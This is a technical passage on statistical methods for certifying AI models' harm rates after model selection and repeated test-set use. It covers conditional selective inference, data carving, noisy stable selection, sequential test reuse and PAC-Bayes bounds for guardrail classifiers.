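Splitting, thinning and fission all withhold some information from selection and save it for the certification test. In conditional selective inference, the developer uses all the data both to choose a candidate and to test it, but compares the result only with datasets that would have led to the same choice. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, state the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." Such a test has conditional validity, as does a test on separate certification data.

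### One observation reported only above 3

The simplest example that Fithian and colleagues give is a single measurement Y from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst reports Y only if it exceeds 3. Reported values then follow a truncated normal distribution, which is the part of the bell curve above 3, scaled up so that its total probability is 1. For any y above 3:

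Pr(Y ≥ y | Y > 3) = Φ(μ − y) / Φ(μ − 3)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A 95% interval contains every μ for which this probability is between 2.5% and 97.5%.

| Observation | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1.14 to 5.06 | −33.8 to 4.15 |
| 6 | 4.04 to 7.96 | 3.96 to 7.96 |

The correction hardly changes the interval for 6, because a measurement with a mean near 6 nearly always exceeds 3, so the analyst would have reported it without the selection. It changes the interval for 3.1 much more. If the mean is far below 3, the rare measurements that exceed 3 do so by only about 0.08 on average when the mean is −10 and 0.07 when it is −11, so the analyst can't use an observation just above 3 to tell these means apart. Exceeding 3 is good evidence against a low mean, but the analyst has already used that evidence to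 decide what to report. Against a mean of zero, the ordinary p-value for 3.1 is 0.001 and the conditional one is 0.72.

Counts of harmful responses work the same way. Suppose a regulator sees a model only if it has already passed the developer's own 5% test, and must judge it on the same 1,000 prompts. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) shows that requiring a p-value of at most δ² corrects for this kind of filtering. With δ at 5%, the threshold becomes 0.25%, so the regulator could accept at most one harmful response instead of four.

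### The winner among several candidates

When the developer picks the model with the fewest harmful responses, the selection event is that this model beat all the others. The probability of that event depends on the other models' risks, which the developer doesn't know. Neufeld and colleagues explain the usual solution, which is to treat the other models' scores as fixed at their observed values. The selection event is then that the winner scored better than the runner-up, and the runner-up's score replaces the 3 in the previous example.

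Sood shows that the resulting test has a simple form. If p₁ is the winner's p-value and p₂ is the runner-up's, the winner passes when:

p₁ ≤ δ × p₂

Ignoring the jumps in the exact test, the p-value of a model exactly at the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the p-value is known to be below p₂, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and p₂, so it has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest 5% of that range.

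Let F(x) be the probability that a model whose true harm rate equals the limit gives at most x harmful responses to the 1,000 prompts. If the winner gives x harmful responses, the runner-up gives r, and their errors are independent, the conditional p-value is F(x) / F(r − 1). The table shows this p-value for a winner with two harmful responses.

| Runner-up's harmful responses | 95% upper bound on the winner's risk |
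|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 0.92% |
| 8 | 0.70% |
| 20 | 0.63% |

If the runner-up has 20 harmful responses, the bound is the same as for a model fixed in advance, but if it has 3, there is no useful bound. A model can then win only with two or fewer harmful responses, and the winner had exactly two, so its count gives no evidence of safety beyond the win itself. With normal data, the same effect produces the infinite average width mentioned in an earlier section.

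The test can therefore fail to certify a model because another candidate is also good. If the best model gives no harmful responses and the runner-up gives two, the test doesn't certify the best model, although both models would pass a test with a Bonferroni correction for 8 candidates.

Sood also explains that conditioning has more power than testing every candidate only when the rivals are clearly unsafe, so that even the best of them has a large p-value. If the seven rivals are right at the limit, the smallest of their p-values averages 1/8, so the winner has to pass at roughly 5% / 8, the Bonferroni level.

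Stronger assumptions can give a much smaller p-value when there is a near tie. Fithian and colleagues consider two measurements, 2.9 and 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, where the analyst tests whether the larger one has a mean of zero. Treating the other measurement as fixed at 2.5 gives a p-value of 0.30, while assuming its true mean is zero gives 0.007. The developer would need a similar assumption about the runner-up's true risk, but has no good basis for one.

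### Why language-model evaluations rarely fit

The formula F(x) / F(r − 1) assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but the 8 models answer the same prompts. Suppose two models are at the limit and share half their failures. When one gives four harmful responses and the other gives fewer, the test certifies the winner 6.4% of the time, compared with 4.8% if their errors were independent, so the shared failures break the guarantee. With other counts or more candidates, dependence can make the test too strict instead.

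A correct test would need a statistical model of how often the models fail on the same prompts. With eight models, each prompt has 256 possible patterns of failure, and 1,000 prompts with rare failures are too few to estimate the probabilities of most of these. The developer could make the errors independent by giving each model its own 125 prompts, but a model with a failure rate at the limit would answer all 125 harmlessly 28% of the time, so even a perfect score would be too weak to certify a model.

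The other obstacle is that the developer must be able to write down the selection rule. This is easy for a rule like "fewest harmful responses", but if a committee reads transcripts and picks the model that seems most trustworthy, there is no rule that anyone could apply to hypothetical datasets. Neufeld and colleagues therefore consider the method poorly suited to ad hoc, unrecorded exploration. Even automated rules can cause problems. In their analysis of gene-expression data, conditioning worked only with certain clustering algorithms, could not be used with the data preparation they applied for the other methods, and gave results that changed with the algorithm's random seed.

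Searches are harder still to handle when a language model proposes new prompts after reading earlier failures. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem with SIREN, a reporting method that starts only after the search has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and scores them on items the search never used. SIREN repeatedly divides these items into two parts, using one to give each candidate a weight and the other to score the weighted mixture. It estimates uncertainty by reweighting whole items, keeping all the candidates' scores on each item together to preserve the dependence between candidates.

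SIREN still doesn't certify the winner. Its theory holds for large samples and doesn't cover picking the top scorer unless the developer smooths the choice or assumes a clear enough lead. The main experiments also weighted models almost equally. Under the same formula, a model with a harm rate of 0.2% would get only about 2% more weight than one with 2%, so the interval would describe roughly the shortlist's average harm rate.

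### Data carving

Fithian and colleagues propose data carving, a compromise between sample splitting and full conditioning. The developer chooses a candidate with one part of the data, as in sample splitting. The test then uses the held-out part and any information in the first part that the selection did not use.

Their example has two independent measurements, Y₁ and Y₂, with the same mean μ and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst studies μ only if Y₁ exceeds 3. Splitting discards Y₁ and gives the interval Y₂ ± 1.96. Carving uses the distribution of Y₁ + Y₂ given that Y₁ exceeded 3. If μ is far above 3, Y₁ was almost certain to pass, so the selection removed almost none of its information about μ. The carved interval is then close to the ordinary interval for an average of two measurements, which is ± 1.39, and the splitting interval is about 41% longer. If μ is far below 3, Y₁ provides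 almost no information after the selection, and carving does about as well as splitting.

The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 prompts if the candidates' errors are independent. Suppose the developer chooses a model using 500 prompts, and the runner-up gives six harmful responses. A model at the limit would beat the runner-up, with five or fewer, 62% of the time. It would give four or fewer across all 1,000 prompts 2.9% of the time. The chance of four or fewer in total, given that the model won, is therefore 2.9% / 62%, or 4.7%. The developer can certify a winner with up to four harmful responses in total, whereas splitting the prompts allows only one harmful response in the second half.

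If the runner-up gives four or five harmful responses, the carved test allows three in total. If the runner-up gives three or fewer, or ties with the winner, using the total has no advantage, and the developer can use the ordinary test on the second half. The table compares this version of carving with other procedures by their chances of certifying a safe model, assuming that errors are independent and safe models have a risk of 0.2%.

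| Procedure | One safe, seven at 2% | One safe, seven just over 1% | Two safe, six just over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose with 500 prompts, test on 500 | 73% | 58% | 68% |
| Carve after choosing with 500 | 90% | 60% | 68% |
| Choose and test with all 1,000, conditionally | 94% | 58% | 16% |
| Test all 8 on 1,000 | 68% | 68% | 90% |

When the safe model stands out, full conditioning nearly matches the 95% power of a test on a single candidate fixed in advance. With two safe models, full conditioning almost always fails because each model keeps the other from winning clearly. Carving retains some power in that case because the held-out prompts always provide some evidence.

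Fithian and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, some other test is never less powerful than a splitting test and is sometimes more powerful. The gain is largest when selection uses most of the data. They simulated regressions with 100 observations, 200 variables and seven real effects. When they used 75 observations for selection and the selection found all seven effects, splitting detected each one 47% of the time and carving 97%. Full conditioning detected each one 80% of the time. Holding out two observations raised this to 91%, a jump they could not explain.

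Drysdale (2023), in *A parametric distribution for exact post-selection inference with data carving*, also found that a small held-out set was enough. In one simulation with moderately strong effects, holding out 15% of the data gave carving 16 percentage points more power than full conditioning and 37 points more than splitting. Holding out another 10% added only five points.

Carving needs much more from the developer than splitting does. The selection data count as evidence in the test, so they need expert labels and a statistical model that describes them correctly. The developer also has to write down the selection rule and work out a new distribution for each rule. Earlier methods computed this distribution with slow simulations. Drysdale found an exact formula, based on the sum of a normal and a truncated normal variable, but it requires normal data, a known variance and a selection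 rule made of linear inequalities. The test result still depends on how the data happened to be split.

### Methods that give only unconditional validity

A developer who needs only unconditional validity can avoid the extremely wide intervals. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a hybrid method by Andrews and colleagues that starts with intervals wide enough to cover every candidate's true value at once. It then computes the conditional interval for the winner, assuming that the winner's first interval contains its true value. This stops the final interval from becoming excessively wide after a near tie, but *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid method gives up conditional coverage.

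Sood compares the hybrid with a simpler procedure that divides the failure probability between a conditional test and a simultaneous test, such as Bonferroni, and accepts either result. The hybrid is always at least as good, but Sood concludes that it can't be much better.

The simpler procedure is easy to apply here. The Bonferroni test allows each of the 8 models up to two harmful responses, which uses a 2.1% chance of error out of the permitted 5%. The developer can use the remainder for a conditional test, which also certifies a winner with three harmful responses if the runner-up has at least ten. With one safe model and independent errors, this succeeds 85% of the time when the other models' harmful-response rates are 2%, and 68% when they are just over 1%. The shortlist of two from an earlier section succeeds 81% and 67% of the time and remains valid when models fail on the same prompts,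 so assuming independence adds very little.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents the zoom correction, which allows any dependence between candidates. It builds a confidence region for all the candidates but assigns most of the failure probability to those close to the lead, because a candidate far behind was unlikely to win. As the winner's lead grows, the interval approaches the ordinary one for a candidate fixed in advance. The hybrid method's interval stays slightly wider, because the method always reserves part of the failure probability for its first step.

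A simple version of the zoom correction starts with the ordinary Bonferroni margin of error and reduces the correction only if some rival trails the winner by more than four times that margin. For 8 candidates near the 1% limit, the margin is 0.86 percentage points by a rough normal approximation, so a rival would need about 34 more harmful responses than the winner for the correction to shrink. A rival with a 2% risk gives only about 20 in total, so in the running example this version would nearly always apply the full Bonferroni correction. It is more useful for a long list with many candidates that are clearly worse, such as hundreds of prompts, most of which lead to harmful responses 10% of the time.

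### When the assumptions are worth making

For pass/fail outcomes, exact conditional tests exist when the candidates have separate data. Fithian and colleagues describe a clinical trial in which different patients receive a placebo or one of several treatments, and the analyst studies the treatments with the fewest heart attacks. For each chosen treatment, the test holds fixed the other treatments' results and the total number of heart attacks in the chosen and placebo groups. Only the split of that total between the two groups remains random. If the treatment has no effect, the split has a known distribution, cut off at the point where the treatment would no longer have been chosen. This is a version of Fisher's exact test, but it compares a treatment with a placebo, whereas a certificate compares a model with a fixed limit.

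Data on AI systems can also be independent. In the earlier example of weekly incident counts from live traffic, the counts are independent if each candidate served different users, so Sood's ratio of p-values applies directly. The ratio works well if one candidate has far fewer incidents than the rest. As with thinning, the developer needs a suitable model of the counts if incidents cluster.

Whole-number counts also cause ties and make exact tests stricter than necessary. Sood's theory removes the jumps by adding a random number to the p-value. For example, a model with five harmful responses in 1,000 would get a random p-value between 2.9% and 6.6%. This uses the full 5% permitted, but two developers with identical results could reach different decisions. Sood notes that a developer can remove the randomness afterwards.

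Normal approximations are especially risky here. Fithian and colleagues warn that an approximation that works well for ordinary data can become much worse after conditioning, because the test then depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Harm rates near 1% are already hard to approximate, and choosing the lowest of several rates moves the result further into the tail.

For the developer with 1,000 shared prompts, carving could add as much as 17 percentage points of power to a 500/500 split, but only if the rivals are clearly unsafe and the errors are independent. Moving to a 372/628 split gains 11 of those points without any assumption about how the models' failures are related. Carving is a better choice when selection needs most of the data, follows a fixed algorithm and uses approximately normally distributed measurements, as in Fithian and colleagues' regressions.

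## Stable selection and repeated use of one test set

A conditional test corrects for the exact rule that picked the winner, so the developer has to write that rule down. The developer can instead limit how much any single example influences the choice. If changing one label hardly alters each candidate's chance of selection, the choice depends little on chance variation in the sample, and the developer can test the winner on the same data after a modest correction. Limiting what the developer learns from each test has a similar effect when one certification set has to be used for a series of models.

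### Stability and its correction

The precise definition comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. A selection procedure is ε-stable if, for any two data sets that differ in one example and any group G of candidates:

Pr(select from G, first data set) ≤ e^ε × Pr(select from G, second data set)

These probabilities come from randomness inside the procedure. Choosing the candidate with the fewest harmful responses involves no randomness, so it isn't stable for any ε. When two candidates are nearly tied, changing one label can raise a candidate's chance of selection from 0 to 1.

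The developer can make the choice stable by adding independent noise to each candidate's count and picking the candidate with the lowest noisy count. The noise usually follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Changing one prompt can shift each count by at most one, and the gap between two counts by at most two, so noise with a scale of 2/ε is enough.

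Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved how much a stable choice can raise the chance of an error. Cho and colleagues turn this into a corrected failure probability for the test:

δ′ = (δ − β) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/β)/2))

Here β is a small allowance for unusual samples, and the developer picks the value that makes δ′ largest. Replacing all n examples could change a candidate's chance of selection by a factor of up to e^(nε). But the differences between two random samples mostly cancel out, so the correction depends on ε√n. With 1,000 prompts and ε = 0.016, the worst-case factor is about 9 million, while the exponential correction is less than a factor of 3.

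The table applies the formula to the 1,000 prompts, with δ at 5%.

| ε√n | Corrected failure probability | Harmful responses allowed | Scale of the noise on each count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 4 | 632 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 3 | 126 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2 | 63 |

The correction is mild, but the noise makes the selection almost random. A model with a risk of 0.2% gives about 2 harmful responses and a model with a risk of 2% gives about 20, and noise of this size hides that difference almost completely. If ε√n is 0.5 and the other seven models have a risk of 2%, the developer would pick the safe model about 14% of the time, barely better than the 12.5% from picking at random. The whole procedure would certify the safe model about 12% of the time, compared with 68% for testing all 8 candidates.

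More data improves noisy selection only slowly. The noise in the measured rate falls as 1/√n, as sampling error does, but at a harm rate of 1% its standard deviation is 57 times that of the sampling error, because the noise has to mask a single prompt's full effect on the count, however rare harm is. With a million prompts, noisy selection would find the safe model a little over 90% of the time. Ordinary selection reaches that rate with about 300 prompts.

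### SNPL

Cho and colleagues designed SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) for a different situation, in which there are thousands of candidates and the differences between them are small compared with the measurement error. Their data came from a trial in which a large consumer technology company randomly assigned users to one of two text-message treatments. A policy decides which users receive which treatment. The goal was to raise user retention without breaking two guardrails: retention must not fall below that of the existing policy, and messaging costs must not rise by more than 50%. They used most of the roughly 1.2 million observations to build 2,949 policies and kept about 13,000 observations for choosing and testing one.

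SNPL works in four steps:

1. Compute the corrected failure probability. With their settings, a permitted 10% becomes about 8.1%.
2. Go through the policies in turn. For each, compute a confidence bound on how well it meets each guardrail, take the worst result, add Laplace noise and compare it with a noisy threshold.
3. Stop once ten policies have cleared the threshold, or when none are left.
4. Recompute the bounds for this shortlist without noise, at the corrected level. Return the policy with the best estimated retention among those that meet every guardrail, or keep the existing policy if none does.

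The bounds in the last step hold for the whole shortlist at once, so the researchers can choose any policy that passes, just as a developer who tests all 8 models can choose any model that passes.

Cho and colleagues compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction over all the policies and with splits that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data for selection. Each comparison used 300 samples, drawn with replacement from the 13,000 observations. With bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL's advantage was largest at 8,000 observations, where it found an acceptable policy 300% more often than the best alternative. At 12,000 observations, it found one 99% of the time, while no alternative exceeded 34%, and its average gain in retention was 150% higher. SNPL never returned a policy that violated a guardrail.

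The advantage was smaller with approximate bounds, including the doubly robust ones described earlier. SNPL's detection rate was about 50% higher than the best alternative's at 1,000 observations, but by 4,000 the Bonferroni method achieved larger gains in retention. The approximation was also unreliable in small samples. When there were at most 500 observations and three quarters of them were used for selection, up to 44% of the policies that splitting returned violated a guardrail.

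SNPL does badly when the signal is strong. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and clearer differences between policies, it found an acceptable policy 20% of the time among 2,500 candidates, compared with 54% for Bonferroni and 51% for the best split. With 500 candidates, SNPL succeeded 19% of the time, Bonferroni 63% and the best split 47%. Cho and colleagues therefore recommend SNPL only for large policy classes with weak signals.

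Even in the text-message trial, the noisy selection may not explain the gains. Under the published formulas, the noise on each policy's score has a scale of at least 29 at 12,000 observations, although the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If the experiment used noise of that size, the shortlist was close to a random set of ten policies. Much of the advantage would then have come from testing ten policies instead of 2,949, and would depend on the other data having already produced many good ones. A developer with such data could use it to choose ten candidates in advance and test them with a Bonferroni correction, without adding noise.

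### The reusable holdout

Many developers also test one version, change it, and test again on the same prompts. Each result influences the next version, so after a few rounds the test set has become selection data. Part of the overstated gain in Hu and Tang's self-rewriting loops came from this kind of reuse.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger of reusing a holdout set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with a random label and 10,000 attributes unrelated to it. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%.

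Their remedy, Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a question, such as a model's error rate, and the algorithm compares the answers from the training and holdout sets. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the experiment, Thresholdout removed the false accuracy, but it used less noise than the proof requires.

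The proof requires very large samples. For eight questions, a budget of one, a 5% failure probability and an error tolerance of 10 percentage points, the theorem requires about a million holdout examples. Eight separate test sets would need about 2,300 examples in total, by Hoeffding's inequality. A 1% harm limit needs a far smaller tolerance, and at half a percentage point the theorem requires nearly 400 million examples.

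Adding noise to the answers requires less data than splitting the test set once there are enough questions. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019) explains that the data needed for k successive questions grows with √k when the answers are noisy and with k when each question gets fresh data. That paper reduced the sample size at which noise becomes worthwhile, but *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) still uses 500,000 to 1,500,000 examples to compare noise with splitting, at a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

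Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, attribute part of the problem to guarantees that must hold even against an analyst who is trying to overfit. In their alternative, Guess and Check, the analyst uses one part of the data to guess an answer and its margin of error, and the method uses the holdout set only to check that guess. A successful check reveals little, so later answers lose little precision, but after a failed check the method widens later margins of error to compensate for the extra information revealed. In their experiments, Guess and Check outperformed data splitting even with modest samples.

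### Counting the possible answers

Certification requires only a pass or fail result, which makes it much simpler to account for repeated use of a test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applies this to medical algorithms that developers keep updating. Four of the six researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was considering how to allow such updates without a new review each time.

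Suppose the developer learns from the test set only whether each version passed. The first version doesn't depend on the test data. The developer may build one second version after a pass and another after a fail, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on. A series of T tests therefore has 2^T − 1 possible versions (255 for eight tests), each determined by the earlier pass/fail results. The union bound applies to all of them, including those the developer never builds.

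Dividing δ equally among the versions is valid but wasteful. Feng and colleagues instead recycle δ, so when a version passes, its share moves to the versions the developer would test next. They also developed two refinements for versions that tend to make the same errors. One uses the correlation among versions tested during a run of failures. In the other, the developer writes down an updating plan in advance, and the method corrects less when the actual updates stay close to that plan.

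A simulation of overfitting began with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. A developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, guided only by which changes passed. Testing each change at the 10% level without correction approved at least one bad change 75% of the time. All the corrected methods kept this error rate within the permitted 10%.

A second simulation measured power, with 800 test cases and up to 15 updates from a developer who retrained on new data. On average, equal division approved 2 updates, recycling approved 4.5, and the two refinements approved 5 and 5.5, so most of the improvement came from recycling. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care data, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure and the test set had 500 admissions, but the gaps were smaller.

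Researchers now apply the same counting to AI agents that improve themselves. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents REUSE, which reveals only decisions and divides the permitted error among all possible decision histories. Its tests are valid in finite samples. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) groups the histories by the number of accepted changes. In eight tests there are 8 ways to reach a first acceptance, 28 to reach a second and 56 to reach a third, so a developer who needs only one acceptance corrects for far fewer than 255 versions.

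Controlling errors across a series of model versions doesn't prevent gradual decline if each version only has to match the one before it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this decline "bio-creep" in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, and it occurred regularly in their simulations of simple approval rules. Holding every version to a fixed limit, such as a 1% harm rate, prevents small permitted losses from adding up.

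### DAEDALUS2

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, chose to reuse test data without fully correcting for it. Their algorithm, DAEDALUS, improves a policy, such as one for choosing which advertisement to show, while the policy is in use. It repeatedly runs the best policy found so far, puts a fifth of the resulting records into a training set and the rest into a test set, and looks for a better policy that passes a safety test. DAEDALUS empties the test set after accepting a policy. A second version, DAEDALUS2, keeps the old test records so that each later test has more data.

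This breaks the independence that the test requires. The first test set helps determine which policy runs next. DAEDALUS2 uses the records from that policy to choose a later candidate, then tests the candidate partly on the first test set. It also uses the test records directly to estimate which accepted policy is best.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that old test records are unlikely to steer the search towards a policy that wrongly passes the test. They expect their confidence bound to be conservative enough to far outweigh this effect, and think the larger test sets are well worth the added risk. The guarantee also holds until the policy first changes. In their experiments, DAEDALUS2 made no errors on two of three problems and erred less than 0.6% of the time on the third, against a permitted 5%.

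These results give weaker support than they appear to. The advertising results, which used real data, averaged only ten trials per setting, and ten trials without an error are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%. The defence also relies on a loose bound, and an exact binomial test has much less slack to absorb the effects of reuse. A search that tries many variants can exploit even single pass/fail answers, as the 75% error rate in Feng and colleagues' simulation shows. DAEDALUS2 may be a reasonable choice for improving advertisements, but a developer who promises a 5% failure probability would have to show that reusing the test set does not push it above 5%.

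### When the test set is used up

How long a set of 1,000 prompts remains usable depends on when the developer stops testing. The table gives the number of harmful responses each model may produce if the developer learns only whether the model passed.

| Planned tests | Stop at the first pass | Stop at the first fail | Continue after either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
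| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | cannot certify |

If a developer stops at the first pass, each new attempt can follow only one history, an unbroken run of fails. Ten attempts therefore need the same statistical correction as ten candidates fixed in advance, even though the developer builds each model after the last one failed. The developer doesn't have to fix the number of attempts either. Rogers and colleagues use shares of 6/(π²t²), which add up to 1 over an unlimited series. If attempt t gets that share of the 5%, the first attempt can have up to four harmful responses and still pass, the second and third up to two each, and the fourth only one.

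Stopping at the first fail suits a developer who releases a series of updates and expects all of them to be safe. The developer tests each update only if all earlier ones passed, so only one history of results can precede each test. This is therefore fixed-sequence testing with models that don't exist yet, and each update can be tested at the full 5% failure probability. But after one fail, the developer can't use these prompts to certify any more updates within that 5%.

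More detailed answers use up the test set faster. If the developer learns the exact number of harmful responses, with ten or more reported as one category, there are eleven possible second models instead of two. Correcting for all twelve models, including the first, lowers the limit for each from three harmful responses to two. If the developer learns which five prompts failed, there are about 8 trillion possible answers, too many to correct for with 1,000 prompts. A developer who reads the failures therefore needs fresh prompts for certification.

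Fresh labels are also worth buying when the allowance falls to one or zero, because a model with a risk of 0.2% then passes at most 41% of the time. They are also worth buying when a model fails but other evidence suggests it is safe, because later versions may keep failing on the same prompts.

As with repeated submissions to a regulator, collecting fresh labels doesn't give each attempt the full 5% permitted error. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) freezes each candidate before collecting a new audit sample, and still divides the permitted error among the candidates. Eight candidates fixed in advance could all be tested on the same roughly 1,065 prompts calculated earlier, but eight successive attempts would each need that many new ones.

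Updates that change few responses can reduce this expense. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial design that reuses patients from an earlier trial when the old and new models both flag them as high-risk, and recruits new patients mainly where the models disagree. In simulated breast cancer screening trials, this design cut enrolment by 46.6% while keeping 80% power. The approach depends on the patients, outcomes and treatment staying comparable, and on how similar the models are. The groups flagged by successive models overlapped by 2.5% to 64.8%. An AI developer could similarly skip relabelling responses that an update leaves unchanged, but old prompts that guided the update would still be selection data.

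A regulator that lends one test set to many developers also risks making many errors at once. Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* that sharing data leaves the expected number of errors unchanged but makes them occur together. Suppose 20 developers each submit a borderline model that passes 5% of the time. With separate test sets, about one model passes per round. If the models share a test set and all fail on the same prompts, usually none passes, but one round in 20 certifies all of them. Dale and colleagues suggest giving each analyst a small random subset of a large pool, which keeps overlap low without tracking who has used which examples.

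## PAC-Bayes bounds: training and certifying on the same examples

Most of the methods so far assume a short list of finished candidates. A developer who trains a model is in effect choosing from an enormous list, because every possible setting of the model's parameters is a candidate. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") let the developer train on all the labelled examples and then certify the model on those same examples. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the amount of information the model has taken from the data.

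### Giving each model a share of δ

The simplest version is the Occam bound, which extends the union bound. Before seeing the data, the developer gives every model h that training could produce a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1. The developer then applies the exact binomial test to each model at level P(h) × δ. An unsafe model passes its own test with probability at most P(h) × δ, so:

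Pr(at least one unsafe model passes) ≤ Σ P(h) δ ≤ δ

The guarantee covers all the models at once, so the developer can use the same examples to decide which one to build. Giving 8 candidates equal weights yields the Bonferroni correction. The list of candidates can also be infinite if the weights are unequal.

Description length offers a natural way to set the weights. Suppose the developer fixes a code that writes each model as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If a model with a b-bit string gets a weight of 2^(−b), the weights add up to at most 1, by a result called Kraft's inequality. After a perfect result, the developer can certify a model if:

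n ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln(1 − α))

With a 1% limit and δ at 5%, the required number of harmless responses is about 298 + 69b, so each extra bit requires 69 more. Picking one of 8 candidates takes 3 bits, which gives the familiar 505. The 1,000 prompts can cover at most 10 bits, enough to pick one word from a list of 1,024, and only if the model gives no harmful responses. A developer who rewrites a system prompt after reading the failures will nearly always need more than 10 bits.

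### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The PAC-Bayes version replaces the single model with a probability distribution over models. The developer fixes a prior distribution P without using the certification examples, and can choose any posterior distribution Q after seeing them. Despite the names, P doesn't have to reflect what the developer believes, and Q doesn't have to follow from Bayes' rule. The bound is still valid if the prior is bad, but it is looser.

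The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h) / P(h)), summed over the models h

If the prior gives 8 candidates equal weight and the posterior puts all its weight on one, the divergence is ln 8, or 2.08. If the posterior splits its weight equally between two, the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39, and if the posterior equals the prior, it is zero. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares this to a restaurant where customers pay for the dishes they took when they leave.

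Let R̂(Q) be the average observed error rate of models drawn from Q, and R(Q) their average true risk. One of the tightest standard bounds states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once:

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Here kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is the same divergence for two pass/fail rates. The upper bound on the risk is the largest value of R(Q) that satisfies the inequality.

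*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) sets out the proof. For any model fixed in advance, e^(n × kl(R̂‖R)) averages at most 2√n over random samples. Averaging over the prior P keeps this limit, so by Markov's inequality the prior average stays below 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. On the log scale, moving from P to a posterior Q adds at most KL(Q‖P), by an inequality that holds for every Q. The probability statement involves only the prior, so the developer may look at the data before choosing Q.

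The certificate covers the average risk of models drawn from Q, so it has the same drawback as the random mixture in the section on cross-fitting. A developer who wants to release one model can put all of Q's probability on that model. The divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), as in the Occam bound, but the extra term ln(2√n) remains. At 1,000 examples this term is 4.1, equivalent to adding six bits to the model's description. Researchers have asked since 2002 whether the term is necessary, and *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) is one attempt to remove it.

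### Certificates for safety judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied these bounds to guardrail models, which classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The risk is the rate at which a guardrail model disagrees with the human labels, counting both missed harms and false alarms.

Developers often adapt a guardrail model to new guidelines with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adaptor. The original model is fixed in advance, so only the adaptor needs describing. A standard LoRA adaptor takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. Lamb and colleagues used a much smaller adaptor, LoRA-GT. In its most compact form, it has one trainable number per layer, rounded to 2 bits. A model with 32 layers therefore needs 80 bits, 64 for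 the layers and 16 for a scale they all share.

The code must also include its own length, which takes 11 more bits here. The divergence is therefore at most 91 × ln 2, or 63.1. The penalty per example is 0.080 with 792 examples and 0.0002 with 300,000. The next table gives the resulting upper bounds on the risk, using the slightly tighter confidence term that Lamb and colleagues used.

| Observed error rate | Upper bound with 792 examples | Upper bound with 300,000 examples |
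|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.4% | 0.02% |
| 15% | 33.5% | 15.8% |

The real certificates are somewhat looser because the description must also include a random seed, a flag for the compression method and a record of which settings the researchers chose. Recording a choice among K settings takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, so training and selection both add to the same description length.

The researchers tested five guardrail models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. The table gives the range across the five models. A certificate of 100% is called vacuous because it rules nothing out.

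| Benchmark | Examples | Certificate, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, standard LoRA | Test error, standard LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36–40% | 14–20% | 100% | 9–11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26–31% | 13–20% | 100% | 8–12% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 18–32% | 14–28% | 100% | 11–12% |
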